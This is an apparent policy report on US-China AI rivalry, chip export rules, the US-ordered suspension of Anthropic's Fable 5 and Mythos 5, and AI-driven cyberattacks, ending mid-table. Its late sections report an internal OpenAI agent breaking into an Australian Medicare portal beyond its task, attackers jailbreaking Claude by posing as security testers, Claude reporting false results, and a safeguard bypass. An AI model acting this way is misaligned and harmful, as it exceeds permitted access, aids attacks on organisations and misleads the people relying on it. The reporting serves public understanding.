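A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models. An Anthropic executive said in July that distillation had helped cut China's lag from 12–18 months to roughly 6–9 months.

The lower range is close to recent independent estimates, but the starting point is more doubtful because the gap on Epoch AI's index has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. The executive may have been using another measure. Even if the gap shrank that much, the figures would not show how much of the change came from distillation.

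Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Some American researchers, including Dean Ball, an executive at OpenAI, say that distillation may have helped Chinese companies earlier but is not the main reason for their recent progress. Ball's view deserves some weight because OpenAI is one of the companies that complain about distillation.

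The best test of how much distillation matters would be to see how Chinese developers fare without access to American models' answers. Better American defences have begun to provide this test, and the first reports suggest that distillation matters to at least one leading developer. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But this claim comes from a single anonymous source, and it is unclear how much the safeguards contributed to the delay.

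### Threats of sanctions and licensed chip sales

In July 2026, US Commerce Department officials warned Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to a US official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies whose covert, industrial-scale distillation amounted to theft, and to put them on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist. In an open letter that month, Nvidia, Microsoft and others warned against "sweeping restrictions" on useful techniques and called for targeted legal and commercial remedies instead.

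Bessent's threat does not seem to have been carried out yet. When Reuters asked the Commerce Department about distillation on 17 November, the department referred reporters to earlier statements, including Bessent's. VOA's 3 December report on the pressures facing Z.AI and Moonshot mentions no new listing.

Z.AI has been on the Entity List since January 2025, when the Commerce Department alleged that it had helped to modernise China's military. The company disputed this. Being on the list does not necessarily stop a developer from releasing competitive models. About six months after it was listed, Z.AI released GLM-4.5, a competitive open-weight model that could run on eight Nvidia chips.

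While threatening Chinese developers, the US government was also allowing them to buy some American chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, had normally refused licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. In January 2026 it began to consider each application on its merits. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, requires sellers to show that there are enough of the chips for American customers. It also limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half the number shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips.

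Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). He thought orders were low because China was trying to develop its own chips, though he believed it was "probably many years behind".

### The November rule on overseas data centres

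Since the United States began restricting chip exports to China in October 2022, Chinese companies have increasingly rented advanced chips in Southeast Asia, which they can use over the internet without shipping them to China. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later (Singh, *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*).

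On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule called "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors" to restrict these rentals. It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it applies while BIS collects public comments. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

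The central provision covers data centres anywhere outside the United States. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The provision also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres that share work count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by dividing its chips between sites.

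BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

By a rough calculation, 12 million TPP is very little for training a frontier model. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. With 16-bit arithmetic, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations a second. If the chips reached 40% of that speed in practice, they would complete about 2.6 × 10²² operations a day. At that rate, a model that needed as much compute as Kimi K2.5 (an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations) would take about 224 days to train, and one that needed as much as Grok 4 (an estimated 5 × 10²⁶) would take about 53 years. A Chinese company could still rent enough chips without a licence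 to run experiments or serve some customers, but not to train a flagship model in a reasonable time.

The rule has several other important provisions:

- Data centres that already rent more than this amount of computing power to Chinese companies need a licence to continue after 17 February 2027. BIS will decide each case separately.
- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland &amp; Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless they involve only pre-approved companies.
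- The rule also covers a non-Chinese customer that rents the chips to train models for a Chinese company.
- Computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, is exempt if the supplier reports it.

The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which included an export control on model weights but was never enforced.

BIS may not have the power to do all this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise that providing computing power as a service was outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed the bill. A court could therefore find that parts of the rule exceed BIS's authority.

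BIS now says some of these rentals were already illegal. A rule from October 2023 banned unlicensed exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In BIS's view, this covers chips in a third country if a Chinese company uses more than half of the data centre's computing power. But the 2023 rule did not say so expressly, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. BIS has advised companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves, though some may have believed they were following the law.

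### The delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

Reuters reported on 26 November that two of China's leading developers expected delays. Z.AI still hoped to finish training and release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, but the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights. On 23 November the company released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says a new design allows GLM-5.4 to match models three or four times as large.

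Moonshot has released a major model about every six months: Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until mid-2027. GSMinfo reports that Moonshot has given up a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe and from Chinese chipmakers. As OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to distil, Moonshot also began using models from Google and Meta.

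Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that defences against distillation do more to slow improvements to existing models, while limits on rented chips will have a major effect on pretraining new flagships. But defences against distillation reportedly delayed a flagship too, GLM-5.5.

The rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its report, and existing rentals could continue until February, so the delays the rule may cause are still forecasts. They also depend on Chinese companies failing to find other suppliers and on BIS refusing most licences. Moonshot's forecast is for the worst case, in which the company loses all its overseas computing power.

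### Whether chip controls slow China

Chip controls had slowed some Chinese developers before the new rule. DeepSeek delayed a model in 2025 after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Government officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's chips.

Chip shortages may affect running models even more than training them. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* describes slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections at Chinese companies in 2025. Moonshot publicly acknowledged that Kimi K2 was slow. Publishing the weights helped because companies elsewhere with better chips could run the models for users. Chip controls may therefore have given Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights, and so helped their models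 spread abroad.

Chinese models kept improving under the controls, as critics point out, but Chinese companies were never completely cut off from American chips. Mint put the value of banned chips that entered China over a few months in 2025 at $1 billion. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which US rules bar from export to China. If he is right, the controls failed to keep these chips from Chinese companies, and we can learn little from those models about what strict controls would do.

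Chip controls probably encourage distillation to some extent, since a developer with fewer chips gains more from any method that saves computing power. But distillation also saves money and time, and developers outside China use it without facing any controls. Chinese companies would therefore have good reason to distil American models even if they could buy all the chips they wanted. Chip controls and restrictions on distillation can also reinforce each other, because a developer that can no longer distil needs more computing power, which chip controls make harder to get.

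Another objection to chip controls is that they speed up China's own chip industry. *China’s Z.ai and America’s Self-Defeating AI Strategy*, an August 2025 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, argued that American restrictions were pushing Chinese companies to make their own chips and letting Huawei replace Nvidia. Its main example was Z.AI, which had built a strong model despite being on the Entity List. But the article notes that the model ran on Nvidia chips, so it is weak evidence that Chinese chips could replace them.

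There is better evidence that Chinese companies are working hard to replace Nvidia. In July 2025, Chinese model developers and chipmakers formed an alliance, according to Silicon UK's *Chinese Companies Showcase AI Advancements*. Huawei also showed a 384-chip system that beat an Nvidia system on some measures, though the Nvidia system has only 72 chips. Z.AI and DeepSeek have since worked with Huawei on systems that use its chips.

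American controls are only part of the reason China is trying to develop its own chips. In 2025 the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20, a weaker chip designed for China, and Beijing then warned Chinese companies against buying it, citing security and quality. Orders for the more powerful H200 have also been low. Beijing evidently wants Chinese chips even when American ones are available, so lifting the controls would probably not end the effort. Doing so might weaken it, since many developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training.

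Chan thinks the controls will widen the American lead in the near term but could make China less vulnerable to them in the long run. This seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, though the long-run prediction depends on Chinese chips that are still unproven. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. The controls will affect companies differently. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on Nvidia chips rented abroad, while others already train partly on Chinese hardware.

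### How defensive steps come to look hostile

In international relations, a "security dilemma" is a situation in which one state's steps to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry.

Washington presents its chip rules and its complaints about distillation as protection for American technology. Bessent said American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. But a rival would fear an American lead if it thought frontier models could bring military dominance. Beijing also has reason to want Chinese chips, since Washington can cut off the supply of American ones. As China makes more chips, Washington loses influence over China's AI industry, which gives American officials a reason to tighten controls while they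 still work.

The two sides also interpret the same conduct differently. American officials regard renting chips in Malaysia as a way around export controls, but a Chinese company may have seen it as a way to comply with them. American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique but object to its scale and to the use of fraudulent accounts. Chinese officials reply by defending the technique itself.

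The timing of the November rule could also have raised suspicion, because the Commerce Department issued it as President Trump was leaving for China to meet President Xi. *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) notes that Trump often makes threats over technology before such meetings, so Beijing could easily take the rule as pressure. But the department was also under pressure at home, after reports that it had ignored the smuggling of Nvidia chips. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that American agencies disagreed about issuing it. Beijing would find it hard to tell a measure driven partly by American domestic politics from a planned attempt to hold China back.

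One source at a leading Chinese laboratory said that developers feared an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Singh. Some developers have asked China's industry ministry where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection of their answers begins. Agreeing on that boundary might ease part of the dispute, since China has said it is open to acting against theft of intellectual property and the United States accepts ordinary distillation. It would be harder to agree on who had crossed that boundary, because the records of suspicious accounts belong to the American companies making the accusations.

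## How one government can cut off foreign access to a model

US chip rules limit what foreign companies can use to build models. In June 2026 the US government used the same body of law to order Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to two finished models. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it shut the models off for everyone. The government lifted the controls after 18 days. By then many European politicians had taken the episode as proof that their countries lacked digital sovereignty, the ability to keep using and governing digital technology without another state's permission.

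### Why a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights

Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that when people abroad use a hosted American model, only access to its abilities crosses the border, while the technology stays in the United States. The developer can therefore cut off one customer, one country or the whole world by refusing requests.

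Some customers may not know how much they depend on a particular model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms, programming tools and agents can send requests to the model in the background, and that some switch automatically to the newest version.

A government cannot cut off foreign access to weights that have already been published, so it can at most stop its companies from publishing more. Reddie notes that the Biden-era export control on weights excluded published ones because nobody could practically contain them.

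### Deemed exports

Export controls usually apply to goods or files that leave the country, but American rules also cover some releases inside it. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export*, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code (the human-readable text of a program) to a foreign person in the United States. The rules treat this as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. For instance, if an American company shows controlled chip designs to an Indian engineer in its California office, it may need the same licence as if it had sent them to India. The rule does not apply to naturalised US citizens or permanent residents, according to the bureau's *Deemed exports*.

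BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which tells it privately that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The letter takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department had often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never to deny a product to every foreigner.

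### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, they used it to find and repair weaknesses in important systems before attackers could exploit them. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

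On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter ordered the company to suspend all access to both models by foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers that night, including Americans, but kept its older models running.

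Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and government officials feared that this would give the public the cyber abilities of Mythos 5. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's case from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort.

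Anthropic replied that the letter had given no details of the danger. It said the technique had exposed only a few minor flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially stop new releases of frontier models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that every model tested, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order did not keep that ability from foreigners, because they could get it from a Chinese model.

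The government may also have had other motives. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymous claims that officials feared a China-linked group would reach Mythos through the bypass. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) suggests the government may have wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls because they were available. Others suspected the government was retaliating against Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply-chain risk" in February after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Neither of the last two explanations suggests hostility to allies, but both mean that an ally can lose access to a model because of a US domestic dispute in which it has no part.

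### How access returned, and on what conditions

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The permission covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place.

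The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. But Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations and was still working with the government on access for other partners at home and abroad. Foreign partners therefore still depended on the government's cooperation after the formal licence requirement had ended.

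Lutnick attached conditions. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on security protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department can bring the controls back if Anthropic breaks these commitments or if circumstances change.

Anthropic also published its own commitments for models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. It will give American officials early access to these models and their safeguards, assign staff to help test them, and provide computing power for government research. These commitments give the US government, but not foreign governments, more influence over future releases. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter blocks more harmless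 programming requests too, so customers abroad got back a more restricted product than the one they had lost.

### Whether existing law covers access to a model

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things that the government might try to control: a model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The law applies most clearly to a model's weights, because they are the technology itself. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of those needed to fix any security problem. Some of the model's answers might also qualify as "technology", which the rules define as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This could include an answer that helps someone build a tool for cyberattacks. However, the June letter named the models and did not single out any type of answer.

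Access is the most doubtful of the three, partly because BIS used to treat cloud computing as outside its rules, which also casts doubt on the later rule on rented chips. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS has also said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. The government could reply that access makes distillation possible. But the deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers a deemed export when the possibility of recovering source code does not make object code one.

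The letter also relied on a provision about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered citizens of every country and did not explain what the military-intelligence use was. In January, the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover remote use.

A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may have removed the need for a ruling. The legal doubts did not protect foreign customers, because Anthropic complied with the order within hours, before a court could rule.

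### Limits on the next American model

The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI released it on 26 June to a short list of government-approved partners, but said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that the wider release followed in July.

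This was a request, not an export control, and it also kept the model from most Americans. But the effect on a European company outside the approved group was nearly the same, because it could not use the model and the US government chose the partners. The GPT-5.6 case suggests that foreign users may face delays during US government reviews of new models more often than bans aimed at foreigners. Rozenshtein wrote in June that the government reportedly had no plans to put export controls on other models with similar cyber abilities.

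### How allies reacted

The European Commission said it was assessing the order's practical effects. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and that the case showed why Europe needed more technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate from Emmanuel Macron's party, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who both oppose Macron's politics, joined the calls for AI sovereignty. But Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, thought Europe was better off without the models because their safeguards were inadequate.

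*Dependence Day?* (2026), a note the French AI and Digital Council published three days after the order, described the order as an unprecedented step towards making such cut-offs normal. The Council feared that AI would change from a mass-market product into a scarce resource controlled by a few. It also worried about open-source AI, arguing that talk of existential risk was helping to justify closing off the most advanced models. It wanted Europe to build more computing power, not all of it for American companies, and to recruit engineers from abroad.

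The order also interrupted a plan to strengthen Europe's cyber defences. In early June, about two months after American organisations first received a Mythos model, the EU and Anthropic agreed to give ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos 5. The shutdown suspended the agreement within days.

More than 100 senior American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that European and American cyber specialists continued to trust each other because of years of joint operations and shared intelligence. The damage seems to have been mainly political. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), European officials and other allies were frustrated at how much now depended on decisions in Washington.

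The G7 summit in Évian, France, took place while the models were offline. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met the leaders and called for a US-led international AI coalition with agreed rules on access to advanced models. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe wanted its own AI future with trusted partners, "not in isolation".

Much less is on record from Asia-Pacific governments. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted a software executive, Cynthia Lee of Delinea, who expected the order to "reverberate" in the region and influence how policymakers think about regulation. South Korea had a more direct reason for concern. Semafor reported that American officials thought Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company.

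### What dependent countries can do

A country that relies on American models can try to build its own, use open-weight models, spread its work among several suppliers, or negotiate for secure access. How well each option protects the country depends on whether Washington restricts a single company, as it did in June, or all leading American models.

| Choice | If Washington restricts one company | If Washington restricts all leading American models | Main weakness |
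|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic frontier models | Service continues | Service continues | Very high cost, and no such models yet |
| Open-weight models | Downloaded copies keep working | Downloaded copies keep working | Less capable, with no guarantee of new versions |
| Several suppliers | Users can switch | Users can switch only to weaker models | The strongest models are all American |
| Negotiated access | The contract may provide compensation or a substitute | Protection depends on what Washington would lose | A government can put security before a contract |

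#### Building domestic models

European researchers disagreed about whether Europe should try to build frontier models. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models, chip design and energy-efficient computing. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin also wanted Europe to develop and run its own capable models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute did not believe Europe could compete with models like Mythos and thought it should negotiate access instead.

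Those who doubt that Europe can build its own frontier model in the next few years have the better case. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen said that Mistral had "fallen far behind", and that Europe lacked large data centres and enough electricity. AI Frontiers points out that Meta's planned capital spending for 2026, $125 billion, exceeded Germany's defence budget, yet Meta's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. A European frontier model would also probably need American chips, which Washington can restrict too. Even if European countries pooled their money, they would not quickly get the electricity and chips they lack.

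#### Open-weight models and the value of a few months

Open-weight models are the quickest replacement when a foreign government cuts off access to a model, and the best of them are Chinese. AI Frontiers argues that most work in the European economy does not need the most capable model and that open alternatives are only months behind, so it expected the loss of Fable 5 to do little economic harm in the short run.

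The essay *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* accepts that the gap is short but argues that a few months matter. Its author tried Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on programming work and guessed that it was five or six months behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This is one user's impression, but it falls within the four to seven months that AISI measured for open-weight models on cyber tasks.

The essay's main argument is that losing access to a stronger model harms security because defenders lose their head start on attackers. An attacker needs to find only one way into the large, complex system that defenders have to protect. With the stronger model, defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers' weaker models are good enough to discover them. The same reasoning applies to military work, intelligence and financial trading, where a small advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal.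 It applies much less to a company that uses AI to translate manuals or answer customers.

A country could therefore use open-weight models for routine work and try to secure access to stronger ones for its cyber defences, but it would still depend on someone else for new versions. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned against counting on companies to keep publishing their weights, and wanted Europe to have several providers of its own. Europe also lacks enough computing power to run open-weight models on a large scale.

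#### Several suppliers, and companies' objections to buying European

Some large European companies already use models from several countries. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* reports that Siemens uses the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen alongside American and European ones, and that Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral and DeepSeek, among others.

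Keeping software ready to switch to another supplier's model is probably a company's cheapest protection against an order like the one in June. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AI Frontiers considered comparable to Fable 5, remained available throughout the shutdown, so a customer whose software could use either model could have continued working. But having two American suppliers doesn't help if Washington restricts both.

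Many European companies are reluctant to buy only European technology. Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's National Centre for Scientific Research, says they are likely to resist if they expect higher costs, weaker performance or more complicated systems. The German software company SAP wrote in June that fully local infrastructure "may be neither feasible nor desirable". Companies worried about foreign suppliers may also put off using AI at all.

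Supporters of buying European reply that early customers would help local suppliers grow until they could compete. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, who describes this argument, thinks the companies also have a point. He adds that the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would directly affect only public-sector purchases, and that foreign suppliers could still compete for almost all of these if they showed they protected European interests.

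The essay on GLM-5.2 expresses more concern about the exceptions. It says the proposed law would effectively shut out American-owned suppliers at the highest security level. European defence and intelligence agencies could then lose the strongest models for the work where a few months' advantage matters most. The proposal would protect these agencies from a sudden cut-off by having them give up the best models beforehand.

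#### Negotiating secure access

*Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open* (Ballesteros and Lundblad, 2026) suggests that European buyers ask for contracts that guarantee continued access, make it easy to switch suppliers, provide a fallback if a service disappears, and penalise the supplier for withdrawing it. Such terms might persuade a company to prepare a substitute in advance, but they cannot make it defy its own government. The paper acknowledges that customers have less influence when a government acts on security grounds.

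Another approach is to make a cut-off hurt the United States too. American developers are short of computing power. In May Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. The essay on GLM-5.2 argues that if Europe built large data centres quickly and American developers came to rely on them, cutting Europe off would also hurt American customers. But Europe would first have to speed up environmental reviews and connections to the electricity grid. Running the models in Europe would also mean sending their weights there, which Washington might find easier to control than remote use because it is much closer to an ordinary export.

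American developers already depend on allies for advanced chips, which the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have important roles in making. AI Frontiers suggests that these countries and other middle powers act together to secure access to models. Röttger would go as far as making credible trade threats. Such threats could deter a long, deliberate cut-off, but probably not a sudden one like that of June, when officials acted within days of the model's release and may not have been thinking about allies.

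A procedure agreed in advance would be more useful in that kind of case. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over export controls on AI. In its July action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the Commission aims to create regular arrangements for access to advanced models. Such arrangements could let ENISA and similar agencies ask for an exemption before a shutdown, which they had no way to do in June.

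## Cyberattacks and unauthorised actions by models across borders

When a model breaks into a computer network from abroad, the victim may not know who was responsible or whether anyone intended it. In June 2026, an American company's AI agent got into an Australian government website without being instructed to. The Australian government learned of this from the company nearly three months later.

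### Three ways a model can do harm abroad

A state can use a model to spy on another country or damage its systems. A criminal or other private user can misuse a model for theft, extortion or sabotage. An agent can also break into a computer system during an ordinary task by taking steps its operator did not intend. Developers call this kind of unintended behaviour misalignment.

| Route | Who chose to break in | Who has the best evidence of this |
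|---|---|---|
| Attack by a state | A government | That government, and the developer if the model is hosted |
| Misuse by a criminal or other user | The user | The user, and the developer if the model is hosted |
| Agent acting outside its instructions | Nobody | The company that runs the agent |

In all three cases, someone else holds the best evidence. The developer can search its records of what users asked a hosted model, but has no such records when an attacker runs an open-weight model privately.

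### What models can do in simulated attacks

The clearest measurements of models' ability to attack networks come from "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step simulated attack. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level tasks testing individual cyber skills. No model could solve any of these tasks before April 2025.

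AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three. Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely, so part of the rise from three to six could be luck. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence of improvement. It includes systems that control industrial equipment. The earlier version never finished it because it got stuck in the office part of the network, but the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts.

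According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some people concluded that Mythos Preview was hardly better than GPT-5.5 because they had seen results for its earlier version. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners the later, stronger version.

AISI also estimates the length of the longest cyber tasks that models can complete four times out of five, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the estimate for long tasks is based on only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and the two models solved almost all of them, so the test could not be used to measure the limit of their ability.

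These simulations are easier than attacks on well-defended real networks. AISI tells the model to attack a small, vulnerable network and gives it initial access, so the test does not show whether the model could gain that access itself. The network has no active defenders and lacks security tools that real companies often use. There is also no penalty for setting off an alarm, which might end the attack on a real network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, and cannot say whether it could succeed against well-defended ones.

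However, many real systems are weakly defended. This ability is also no longer limited to hosted models, since the open-weight Kimi K3 has also finished the simulated attack once.

### A Chinese espionage campaign with an American model

The best-documented state campaign used an American model, Anthropic's Claude. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that a group used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic, which detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it Chinese state-sponsored. The company confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

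Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, approved the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, and decided which data to steal. They got Claude to help by posing as employees of real security companies testing their clients' defences. In a case Anthropic had found three months earlier, people directed the model much more closely.

Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

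Because Claude is a hosted model, Anthropic could ban the accounts and trace what their users had done. It spent ten days mapping the campaign and informed the authorities and affected organisations. Its evidence about Claude's role is therefore strong. The link to the Chinese state is harder for outsiders to judge, because Anthropic did not publish the evidence for it.

### The claim that attacks come from Chinese models

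In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models, as Frudd (2026) reported for The Epoch Times. In Reuters' account of the interview, published in The Straits Times, he made the milder claim that attackers are using dangerous Chinese models. Neither report includes evidence for his claims or a Chinese response.

The milder claim is plausible, since some Chinese models are good at cyberattacks and anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The stronger claim is wrong if Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 is accurate, because that group used Claude. Anthropic published another report on misuse in September 2026, and Malpedia, a research index of malicious software, lists 37 group labels under that report. Some of these groups may not be hackers, but the list suggests that misuse of American models is common too.

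Bessent did not say who was using the Chinese models. If a criminal in another country downloads one and attacks a hospital, the Chinese government may not have been involved. Bessent's claim also supported his case for keeping the American lead.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

In the Australian case, an AI agent caused harm that nobody had ordered. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching public spending on medicine. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files.

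OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Australian Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor".

The delay did more political damage than the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened, drawing on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

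| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
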